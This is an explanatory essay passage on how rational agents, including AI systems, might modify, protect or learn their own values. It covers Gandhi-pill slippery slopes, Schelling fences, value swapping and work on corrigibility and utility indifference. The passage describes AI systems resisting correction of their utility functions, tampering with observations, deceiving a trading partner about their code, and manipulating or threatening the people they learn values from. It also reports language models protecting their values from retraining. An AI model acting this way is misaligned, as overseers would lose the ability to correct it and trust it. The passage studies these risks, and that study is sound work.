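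2. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it will pursue its goals better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. If it changes its goals by mistake, it may work against its present goals for just as long.
4. It will therefore study itself carefully before making changes, state its goals explicitly and protect them.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Less hostile changes can also be unwelcome. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on his website, a chess robot would resist having checkers added to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

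Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this claim. At each step, his agent chooses an action and also the policy it will use from the next step onwards, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. It values each combination by the formula

v = u + γv′

where u is the utility of what has happened so far, v′ is the expected value of what will follow under the new policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. The agent uses its current utility function throughout.

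Hibbard proves by contradiction that the agent cannot do strictly better by switching to a different policy. If it could, the new policy would lead to a better choice than the old one in some later situation, as measured by the agent's current utility function. But the old policy already selects the best choice by that measure in every situation.

The proof assumes that γ is constant, that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. The first assumption excludes agents like Hugo, who would gladly have rewritten his impatient later self. The last excludes most of the interesting reasons for changing one's values.

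Hibbard's agent can still learn by updating its predictions from what it has observed, and it may improve its hardware. Hibbard (2015) later argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the kind of behaviour Omohundro described consists of actions rather than drives. That seems right in this case. A chess program will protect its utility function if it predicts that it would win fewer games with a different one, so it doesn't need an extra desire to stay the same.

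### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, pointed out that Hibbard's result depends heavily on how an agent evaluates the future. They compared three agents that can replace their own utility functions at any time:

- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
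- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but it predicts its future actions as if changing itself would have no effect on them.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its future actions.

In their example, a program plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score of 1. Suppose it has ten games left, gets 1 for each win, and would win eight if it kept trying and none if it stopped caring. The three agents would evaluate the change as follows.

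| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of changing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Stays the same |

The hedonistic agent expects to give every game full marks after the change, so it exploits the bug. By the same test, Clara should take the pill that makes her love watching paint dry. Everitt and colleagues consider this agent the most dangerous of the three, because once everything satisfies it, it may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function.

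The ignorant agent doesn't want to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing, because it expects to win eight games whatever it does to itself. It might therefore damage its own circuits without realising that it will win fewer games as a result.

The realistic agent follows the current-values rule. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts with an optimal policy under its original utility function, any changes it makes to itself will leave its later choices just as good by that function. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, for example. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never changes itself, though his result also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties at random.

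This agent is safe only in a limited sense. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges later values by the ones it started with. It may also tamper with the chessboard program so that it appears to win, since the theorem covers changes to its utility function but not to the information it receives. In experiments, some trained language models have acted in ways that would protect their values from retraining, although these models don't have the explicit utility functions that the theorems assume.

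A less capable agent might want to preserve its values but not know how. *Preference stability* notes that such an agent may not understand which changes to its code would lead to which results. It would then have to choose between staying as it is and risking a change it couldn't evaluate.

### Values about one's own values

An agent can also have values that are best satisfied by changing them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by replacing the stored function with one that is always zero. He calls this a very obscure utility function and doubts that anyone would want to build a system with it.

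People have more familiar desires of this kind. Suppose a man assigns a value of 6 to the pleasure he would get from gambling over the next year and 9 to becoming someone who doesn't want to gamble. If a pill would remove his desire to gamble, then under the current-values rule he should take it. He would give up one value only because another of his current values matters more to him. Gandhi could also refuse his pill on these grounds if he cared about remaining gentle as well as about the people he might kill.

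An agent can act differently after learning something without changing its values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, it starts to pursue the relevant goal, but its utility function already covered both cases. It would have a reason to delete the part that no longer applies only if storing that part took a lot of resources, which is another of Omohundro's exceptions.

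### Changing values to influence other people

Omohundro's remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more important in practice. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let its enemies know. If they believe it will retaliate, they may leave it alone, and then it will never have to take revenge.

Miller and colleagues develop this idea for an AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI system with general abilities at least comparable to ours. They think three conditions will hold in most cases where such a system would want to change its utility function:

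1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is the current-values rule, and the other two explain how an agent could meet it. Others can treat the agent differently because of the change only if they can see it. The theorems above exclude any benefit from such treatment, because Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself.

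Miller and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a promise. Suppose a system wants only to make paperclips. It can make 10 if a woman called Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has cooperated, it can make 7 by keeping its promise or 10 by breaking it, so it will break it. Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate, so the system makes none.

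Now suppose the system visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. After Alice cooperates, keeping its promise is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the system will pay her. Alice can see this and agrees to cooperate. The system then gets 7 instead of 0 by its original utility function, so it should make the change.

The system would do even better if it could deceive Alice into believing it had changed, because it would then keep all 10. She therefore has reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the system has reason to make its code easy to inspect. A good reputation could sometimes earn the same trust without any change of values. But reputation is less reassuring in an agent that can modify itself, since the agent could cheat once and then make itself honest to regain trust.

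Making oneself honest can also be a mistake. Miller and colleagues imagine a system defending a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose these results are worth 10, 0 and 7 to the system. If everyone knows the system can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, which is worth 7. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The system then gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 5.

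An agent may also want to change its values to bargain better. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself find any share under $80 unbearable can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two agents that have both made this change will get nothing. In another example, a paperclip maker expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it gives itself a horror of green paperclips. The enemies then hurt it by making green paperclips, and so produce what it originally wanted, more paperclips.

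Competition could make these changes much larger. If only the most trusted agents survive, each has to care slightly more about its allies, and slightly less about its original goal, than its rivals do. Miller and colleagues argue that in the most competitive conditions, agents would lose almost all of their original goals unless they agreed on a limit. They present this as a challenge to the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They accept that the thesis would hold in full for a system so powerful that it didn't need to worry about how others treated it.

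### Trading values with someone else

In a comment on the post about Gandhi, the LessWrong user Mestroyer described two agents who would want to exchange their values. Alex is a talented painter who cares only about how much good music exists, and Beth is a talented composer who cares only about how many good paintings exist. Suppose each can produce 10 works a year of the kind they are good at, or 1 of the other kind.

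If they keep their values, Alex writes one song and Beth paints one picture, so each has a utility of 1. If they exchange values, Alex will want to paint and will produce 10 paintings, and Beth will want to compose and will produce 10 songs. By their original values, each then has a utility of 10, Alex from Beth's songs and Beth from Alex's paintings. The current-values rule seems to recommend the swap to both of them, although each would stop caring about the only thing they now care about.

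It matters, however, that both of them go through with it.

| | Beth keeps her values | Beth changes her values |
|---|---|---|
| Alex keeps his values | 1 song, 1 painting | 11 songs, 0 paintings |
| Alex changes his values | 0 songs, 11 paintings | 10 songs, 10 paintings |

Alex does better by his original values if he keeps them, whatever Beth does. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 song instead of none, and if she changes hers, he gets 11 instead of 10. The same is true of Beth and paintings. If they choose separately, neither should change, and they will get only 1 song and 1 painting respectively. They need a way to make each change depend on the other, such as a machine that alters both minds at once or neither.

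If Alex and Beth can enforce an agreement, they may not need to change what they care about. Alex could sign a contract to paint 10 pictures if Beth writes 10 songs, and each would again get 10. This is an ordinary exchange, like Nadia's trade of free time for money.

A contract is also easier to adapt if something goes wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Beth will fall ill at the start of the year and write nothing. Under a contract that releases Alex in that case, he could go back to writing his one song, so his expected utility would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. After a swap, he would keep painting because he would no longer care about songs, so his expected utility by his original values would be only 0.8 × 10 = 8.

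One advantage of the swap is that it needs no supervision. A court can count 10 paintings, but it may not be able to tell whether Alex tried to make them good. If he has come to care about paintings, he will try without being watched. So the swap could be worth more than the contract if supervision would leave Alex worse off by more than 0.2, or if he would paint carelessly under the contract and Beth would compose carelessly in return.

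### Is it rational to act on a profitable disposition?

When people can't enforce a contract, they have to trust each other. David Gauthier, who defended resolute choice, thought that this makes it rational to be trustworthy. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. We can often gain from an agreement if everyone keeps it, even though each of us could gain more by breaking our own promise.
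2. We can't reliably hide an intention to break our promises, so other people would exclude us from these agreements if we had one.
3. It is therefore better for us to be disposed to keep our promises.
4. An act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in our interests to have.
5. So it is rational to keep our promises even when breaking them would be better for us.

Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like this, but he rejects the fourth step. He imagines being on a desert island with somebody who keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless Parfit obeys. Neither can hide anything from the other. To avoid becoming a slave, Parfit makes himself ignore all threats, which is reasonable. Then the other person has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. The fourth step implies that it would be rational for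 Parfit to refuse and die.

Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later held that we should act on a disposition only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit answers by changing the story so that ignoring threats had saved his life earlier. On the revised view, he should still refuse to give up the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could say instead that the disposition has to benefit us when we act. But that would undermine his case for keeping promises, because being trustworthy mostly helps us when we make an agreement and may only be a burden when we have to keep it.

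Parfit's other example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was clearly rational. But while he is insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does no good, since the robber already knows that he is insane. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it results from a disposition that is worth having. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and thinks such acts are regrettable side effects of a good decision.

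Gauthier might say that we'd be better off if we accepted his view, perhaps because we can't make ourselves disposed to do things we consider irrational. Parfit replies that this wouldn't make the view true. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the beliefs would still be false.

Parfit seems right about the coconut, because the man who refuses to hand it over still wants to live. But if an agent changes its values and not just its dispositions, its later acts needn't frustrate its aims. When the paperclip maker that has learned to hate breaking promises pays Alice, it maximizes its new utility function, though by its original function the payment wastes 3 paperclips. On either view it was right to change its values, since it couldn't have got the other 7 paperclips otherwise.

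The original agent would like the change to wear off, as the drug does once the robber has gone. It could arrange this by hiding a program that restores its old utility function after Alice has cooperated and before it has to pay her. If Alice suspects such a program exists, she has no more reason to cooperate than she had before the change.

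## Can a series of acceptable changes lead somewhere unacceptable?

Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he can foresee the deaths. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering him a series of pills instead. Each pill lowers his reluctance to kill by 1% of its original strength and comes with a million dollars. The first pill seems worth taking, because a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

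Perhaps the original Gandhi would like to take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he trusts himself to stay peaceful. But the 95% Gandhi will decide whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five points worse, Gandhi will eventually kill anyone he meets. Each Gandhi approves of the few pills he plans to take, but the result would horrify the original.

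### How far would he slide?

Alexander gives no formula, so the model that follows is the present author's own. Suppose each self counts a million dollars as 1 unit, and counts the harm of taking *d* further pills as 0.1 × *d*². The harm grows with the square of *d* because a slightly less peaceful successor is almost harmless and a very different one is a disaster. The value of *d* further pills is then

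V(d) = d − 0.1d²

| Further pills | Value to the self who is deciding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 |
| 100 | −900 |

Every self would most like to take five more pills and would break even at ten. The problem arises because each self counts from its own level. The 95% Gandhi counts from 95, so a sixth pill is worth 0.9 to him. If he still counted from 100, that pill would lower his total from 2.5 to 2.4, and he would refuse it.

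A naive Gandhi, who ignores that he will revise his plans, always plans to take five more pills. His target drops from 95 to 94 after one pill and to 93 after two. He ends up at 0 with $100 million, an outcome the original Gandhi values at −900.

A sophisticated Gandhi predicts what his later selves will do. Suppose he can't bind them, and that any self who is indifferent about a pill refuses it. We can find out where he would stop by working back from 0:

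1. At 0 he has no reluctance left to lose, so the slide ends there.
2. At any level from 1 to 9, taking a pill leads all the way to 0. That is fewer than ten pills, so it is worth something to the self who decides. At 9, for example, it is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. He takes the pill.
3. At 10, taking a pill also leads to 0, but now the total is ten pills, which are worth nothing. He refuses, so 10 is a stopping point.
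4. At any level from 11 to 19, he slides to 10 and stops. At 20, that slide would again be worth nothing, so he refuses. The pattern repeats all the way up.

He therefore stops only at multiples of 10. Since 100 is one of them, the original Gandhi refuses the first pill, foreseeing that he would end up at 90 and gain nothing. He avoids the disaster, but he also gives up the 2.5 units he could have had by taking five pills and stopping.

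The exact stopping points don't mean much. If Gandhi had started at 95, he would have taken five pills, stopped at 90 and made the full gain of 2.5 without any commitment. If indifferent selves accepted pills, the stopping points would be multiples of 11, and the original Gandhi would take one pill, stop at 99 and gain 0.9. Regardless of these details, a self with foresight never ends up worse off by its own values than if it had refused, because it can always refuse. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids the slide for the same reason.

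### Three doubts about slippery slopes

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003) discuss three objections to slippery-slope arguments in general, and the model helps to answer them.

One objection is that we can refuse a bad later step when the time comes. But the 95% Gandhi won't refuse the sixth pill, because he doesn't think it is bad. Rizzo and Whitman add that in public life, other people usually make the later decision.

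Another objection is that if the slope ends somewhere terrible, a rational person should already find the first step unattractive. The sophisticated Gandhi reasons this way, but the naive Gandhi doesn't. Many real people also overlook distant consequences, so they can learn something they need to know from a slippery-slope argument.

It is harder to justify judging the end of the slope by the earlier self's values. The figure of −900 reflects the original Gandhi's values, and the Gandhi at 0 doesn't think anything has gone wrong. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people may have values about which values to hold, and can use these to choose between possible futures. But they admit that people who do this still judge everything from their present perspective. So the original Gandhi has reason to fear the slide, whether or not he is right about murder.

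### Why an arbitrary line can hold

Alexander recommends a *Schelling fence*. A Schelling point, named after Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people settle on because it stands out, such as a round number. It becomes a fence when someone credibly commits to defending it. If Gandhi can bind himself to stop at 95, he gains the full 2.5.

Stopping at 94 or 96 would be worth 2.4, almost as much as stopping at 95. But if he leaves the exact stopping point open, his later selves will choose a lower one. Keeping the stopping point fixed is therefore much more important than choosing the best one.

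Gandhi needs a way to enforce the line at 95. Alexander suggests that he could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. In the model, Gandhi at 95% would gain 2.5 by continuing to 90, so the possessions must be worth at least that much to him. If they are worth only 2, he will give them up and still gain 0.5. The friend also has to refuse if he asks to move the line to 90, which he will certainly want to do.

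An oath is easier to arrange, but it works only if the later Gandhi still feels bound by it. He may, because the pills affect only his reluctance to kill. If they also weakened his respect for promises, the oath would fail when he needed it, so an agent who expects to change should rely on something the change won't affect.

People sometimes keep to a limit without outside help. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight another ten minutes seems harmless, and at ten past it still does, so he is still playing at sunrise. He suggests that at midnight he should see the choice as between stopping now and having no believable stopping time at all, which is frightening enough to make him turn off the computer.

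This works best for people who don't trust themselves. If the 95% Gandhi expects that crossing the line will take him to 0, he values that at 95 − 902.5 = −807.5 and stays where he is. If he foresees that he would stop at 90, that prospect doesn't deter him, and he needs the friend.

One commenter on the post proposed that Gandhi should treat the slope as a single choice. If each Gandhi will reason as the last one did, deciding to take one pill amounts to deciding to take them all. People say much the same to a recovering alcoholic who is offered just one drink. The view is right about the naive Gandhi, who would take all 100 pills, but too pessimistic about the sophisticated one. A Gandhi who followed it would also lose the gain of 2.5, because he would refuse the first pill even when a fence would make five pills safe.

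Gandhi's steps are also more directly connected than those of Ainslie's smoker, who treats smoking today as evidence that he will smoke tomorrow. Taking the first pill makes Gandhi more willing to take the second, whatever he infers from having taken it.

### What a fence can cost

A fence can block changes that its builder would have welcomed. Suppose Gandhi has handed over his possessions but learns, before taking the first pill, that each pill will earn him $3 million. Taking *d* pills is now worth 3*d* − 0.1*d*² to him. He would like to take 15, which are worth 22.5, but the fence stops him at five, which are worth 12.5.

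*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019), a later post on the same forum, warns against fences where circumstances change quickly, because people can end up keeping a rule out of habit. It recommends fences for things whose benefits are distant and hard to measure, such as always being home for family dinner, because a parent who is busy with work can easily justify missing any one dinner. A commenter on that post suggests that people should never break a rule but may change it, provided they first work out the new rule and check that they prefer its results.

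That advice is sensible for someone with stable values but dangerous for Gandhi, because at 95% he would check the results of a line at 90 and like them. Rizzo and Whitman describe this problem in law and everyday life. A student who can't get an exception to the rule on make-up exams can argue instead that the rule should include an exception for cases like his. So if Gandhi wants some flexibility, he should write the conditions into the original agreement, for example by telling his friend to move the line to 85 if the price rises to $3 million.

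Another commenter on the 2019 post objected that a fence may conceal a change of values without preventing it. A person may keep doing what she used to approve of while resenting it more and more. Someone else replied that people cultivate virtues by repeated action, so keeping to the fence strengthens the values behind it. The objector accepted that this probably happens, but thought the conflict between the person's values and her behaviour was the larger effect.

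Who is right depends on what causes the change. Gandhi's values change only when he takes a pill, so a fence that stops him from taking pills also stops the change. Parfit's Russian nobleman changes as he gets older, so the document he signs can make him give up his land but can't keep him a socialist. Most people are between these two cases. A woman may become less attached to her ideals if she skips a weekly meeting with friends who share them, but she may also lose interest while attending every week.

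### The same mechanism in law

In politics, a decision can change what people find acceptable without any pill. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. This can happen even if nobody's values change. For example, a register of gun owners might lead to confiscation because the police would know which houses to search. But in what Volokh calls an *attitude-altering* slope, the first decision changes people's opinions about what is right.

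He thinks this happens because people often take the existence of a law as evidence that it is justified. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote might reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. People don't have time to study every question, so they rely on the law, and if the law is wrong they will be wrong too.

Volokh's main example begins in 1979, when the United States Supreme Court approved tracking the telephone numbers a person dials. In 2001 Congress debated similar powers over email and web browsing. Most people on both sides assumed that the telephone decision was correct and argued only about whether the internet was relevantly similar. Like the 95% Gandhi, they measured the next change from the new level instead of the original one.

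There is some direct evidence that laws change opinions in this way. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be stronger when people have no firm views, trust the legal system and find the question complicated, but he calls these conjectures unproven. He also concedes that it is usually very hard to tell whether one law caused a later one.

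Predictions that acceptable changes will lead to unacceptable ones deserve some suspicion. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* points out that people who already condemn an action may be too ready to believe that it will lead to disaster, and that it often seems feasible to stop at each step. For example, opponents of embryo research beyond the fourteenth day say that people who get used to it will go on to accept research on foetuses and newborn babies. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, philosophers widely criticise this argument for its lack of evidence.

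Even an unlikely slippery slope can do harm if people fear it. A measure that most voters would like may fail because some of them worry about what will come next. Volokh calls this the *slippery slope inefficiency*. The sophisticated Gandhi loses his 2.5 in the same way. Volokh suggests that constitutional rights can help, much as the friend does. If the courts firmly protect the right to own a gun or to have an abortion, people who value that right can accept small restrictions on it with less fear of larger ones.

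Sometimes, though, people should welcome a change of attitude. Someone who opposes a broad market in human organs might change her mind after seeing a limited one work well. Volokh thinks she can support the limited market if she has reason to doubt her present view and is fairly confident that whatever persuades other people would persuade her too. Before the abolition of slavery, an American preacher argued that freeing black people might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. He was right about what would follow, but wrong to treat it as a reason against abolition. Gandhi has no comparable reason to doubt his view of murder, and the pills would change it without teaching him anything about killing.

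## Which decision procedure suits an agent that can change its own preferences?

Unlike Gandhi's pills, some changes of value are corrections, and an agent that refuses every change will keep its mistaken values. Suppose a library uses a program to choose its books and events. Its designers told it to value the number of loans, but they really care about how much readers learn. The program would improve if it came to value learning, but not if it came to value full shelves, which would be much easier to achieve because books that nobody borrows stay on the shelf.

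A good procedure would allow the first change but prevent the second. A fence wouldn't do this, since it only limits how far the program's values can move. Averaging the program's present and future utilities would favour full shelves for the same reason it favoured Clara's pill, unless the program gave such a future self very little weight.

### Keeping current values fixed

Under the current-values rule, the program won't start valuing full shelves, because readers would then borrow fewer books. But it also won't start valuing learning if that would mean fewer loans. It can therefore correct its factual mistakes, but not its designers' mistake of making it value loans instead of learning.

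A fixed value can leave an agent more to learn than this suggests. Hibbard proposes that designers define a utility function by describing something in the world, which the agent then has to find in its own model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must work out who John Smith is and what his health consists of. Hibbard warns that a description may match nothing in the agent's model, or several things. If the library's designers had written "how much readers learn", the program could have improved its idea of learning without changing its values. But they wrote "loans", so the program can become an expert on loans and still have the wrong value.

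### Uncertainty over several utility functions

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should be unsure which utility function is the right one and learn about it from experience. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents of this type. They value each way the world might go, *w*, by the formula

U(w) = P₁(w)·u₁(w) + P₂(w)·u₂(w) + …

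Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the candidate utility functions. P₁(w) is the probability that u₁ is the correct one, given everything that happens in *w*, including what people tell the agent. "Correct" means whatever the designers have told the agent to count as correct, which needn't be what is morally true.

Suppose the library program gives loans a 60% chance of being the correct value and learning a 40% chance. A thriller scores 10 for loans and 0 for learning, and a textbook scores 4 and 8. The thriller is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the textbook is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so the program buys the thriller. If the librarian then says that learning is the point of a library, and this raises the probability of learning to 90%, the thriller is worth 1 and the textbook 7.6, so the program switches to textbooks. It doesn't start valuing full shelves, however easy that would be, because it has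 no evidence that they are the correct value.

The mixture is one fixed utility function, because it gives every complete course of events a single number by a rule that never changes. When the librarian speaks, the program learns more about which course of events it is in, which can look like a change of values. Miller and colleagues' agent, whose goal depended on a mathematical conjecture, learned from a proof in the same way.

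The program therefore has the same reason to protect its mixture as a simpler agent has to protect a single value. Its designers no longer have to pick the right value at the start, but they must pick the right candidates and rules of evidence. If they left learning off the list of candidates, its probability is zero and nothing the librarian says can raise it. If they told the program to believe whoever spoke last, any visitor could make it value full shelves.

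### When an agent steers what it learns

An agent that is learning its values already has some, since otherwise it would have no reason to learn or do anything else. Armstrong points out that it may use them to influence what it learns, which he calls *motivated value selection*. If it learns by asking people questions, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word its questions ambiguously. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

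His example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks it equally likely that cakes or deaths are what matters, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the one that matters. Before it acts, the agent can ask its programmers which is right.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it judges its later actions by its present, evenly split values, it will prefer not to ask. After hearing "cake" it would bake one cake, worth 0.5, and after hearing "death" it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. The agent should instead judge its actions after each answer by the values it would then have. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. The formula for U(w) gives this result because its probabilities depend on what the agent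 hears.

The problem is harder if the agent has worked out in advance that the answer will be "cake". It prefers not to ask, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while its values otherwise stay evenly split and it can still get 1.5 from three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or only one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 units to hear an answer it could already predict.

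The problem arises because the agent knows what it will learn but hasn't updated its probabilities to match. Armstrong proposes a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. An answer can still move the probability that cakes are what matters from 50% to 0% or 100%, provided the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. But an agent that is sure of hearing "cake" must already be sure that cakes are what matters. It will then bake one whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

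Even this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can produce either three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about its values, it will produce three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If someone reliable is about to tell it that the harder one is right, it would then produce one of those, worth 1, so it avoids the conversation. Cakes and deaths still each have a 50% chance of being right, so the agent meets the condition as stated. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. For example, given that deaths are easier, the chance that deaths are right must be the same whether or not the agent asks.

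An agent that met the stronger condition could learn its values without any reason to steer the process. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent, and he suspects the condition may be too strict to be useful. The agent would also have no special wish to discover its values, and would seek information about them, like any other information, only when it would improve a decision.

### Making an agent indifferent to the change

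Armstrong's other remedy is more direct. He had earlier suggested making an AI system indifferent to its off switch by giving the same value to a shutdown signal that gets through as to one that fails. He applies this idea to changes of value. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its new utility becomes

v − (what it expects to get by v) + (what it would have expected to get by u without the switch)

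Suppose the library program's expected utility from loans is 10 units if its values stay the same. If the designers switch it to valuing learning, which is hard to promote, its expected utility is only 4, and its adjusted expectation is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If they switch it to valuing full shelves, its expected utility is 40, and its adjusted expectation is 40 − 40 + 10 = 10. The program therefore has no reason to seek or resist either switch. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues its old values fully until the switch and its new ones fully afterwards.

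The program no longer prefers easy values, but it doesn't prefer correct ones either, so the people who control the switch have to be able to tell which values are correct and which are just easy. Armstrong wants the agent to accept only the changes its program prescribes. He says that getting it to end up with good values is a much bigger problem, which indifference doesn't solve.

Indifference also makes the agent a naive chooser, in the sense that applied to Ulysses. Suppose the program can gain 5 units of loans today or 6 next year, and it knows that by next year it will have switched to learning and won't collect them. It still waits, because it plans as if its values would never change. For the same reason, it will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, also worry in a related paper on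 corrigibility (an agent's openness to correction) that an indifferent agent may let the switching mechanism decay, or build helpers that don't have one.

### Splitting an act into finer acts

All the procedures so far compare one finished utility function with another. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider an agent whose utility function is unfinished because it hasn't yet noticed all the distinctions that matter to it. They call filling in the gaps *value refinement* and prove that an agent should expect to gain from it.

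Suppose the library program is deciding whether to hold an evening event. It gives the event a utility of 5, and its other options are worth less. It has never distinguished a talk from a workshop. When it considers them separately, it finds that a workshop would be worth 8 and a talk 2. Without the distinction, it would have been equally likely to book either, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Now it can choose the workshop and get 8.

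In general, the agent splits an act A into two finer acts with utilities u₁ and u₂. If *q* is the probability that doing A would mean doing the first, then A is worth q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ after the split. The agent doesn't know these numbers beforehand, but it can have expectations about them. London and Mohseni require that

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

where U₀(A) is the agent's current utility for A, and E stands for the average over everything it might discover, weighted by probability. This is their *refinement reflection principle*. An agent that expected further thought to raise its opinion of A would already have a reason to rate A more highly.

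The proof takes three steps:

1. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them. If they differ, and both have some weight, it is greater than the average.
2. So the agent can expect the better of the two finer acts to be worth at least as much as the average of the two. If there is any chance that their values will differ, it can expect the better one to be worth more.
3. By the reflection principle, the expected average is what A is worth to the agent now.

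An agent that refines its best option can therefore expect to do at least as well as before, and better if the finer acts might differ in value. If the library program had assigned a 50% chance to a talk and a workshop both being worth 5, and a 50% chance to one being worth 8 and the other 2, it would have expected 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 from refining.

The gain isn't guaranteed. The program might discover that a workshop is worth 3 and a talk 1, in which case it had overrated events. The agent must also be able to choose between the finer acts. If the event is worth 8 in fine weather and 2 in the rain, the program can't choose the outcome worth 8, because it doesn't control the weather.

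Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each further refinement is expected to add less than the last, the agent should continue until the next refinement's expected gain is less than the value of the time it takes. If successive refinements would add 3, 1 and 0.3 units and each takes time worth 0.5, the agent should make two, for a net gain of 3.

London and Mohseni's theorem is a counterpart to a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, given some standard assumptions. They conclude that a rational agent first refines its values and then maximizes expected utility.

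### The arborist, the baker and the honest friend

Refinement can also help people who seem to want the same thing. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. If they cut it in half, each gets half of what they want. Then they think about what they want the orange for. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, for pastries. If those are the only parts they care about, each can have everything they want.

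The gain depends on how much the arborist's and the baker's wishes differ. Suppose the arborist assigns 80% of the orange's value to the seeds and 20% to the rind, and the baker does the reverse. If each takes the part they prefer, both get 0.8 instead of 0.5. If both want only the seeds, separating the seeds from the rind doesn't help them.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement brings expected gains in bargaining like this, and in some contests where one side's gain had looked like the other's loss. They exclude games like chess, in which the rules guarantee that one player's gain is the other's loss. They also assume that the parties share their knowledge of the situation, and they accept that the gains may shrink if the parties don't. For example, an arborist who pretended to need the rind too might get the baker to pay him for it.

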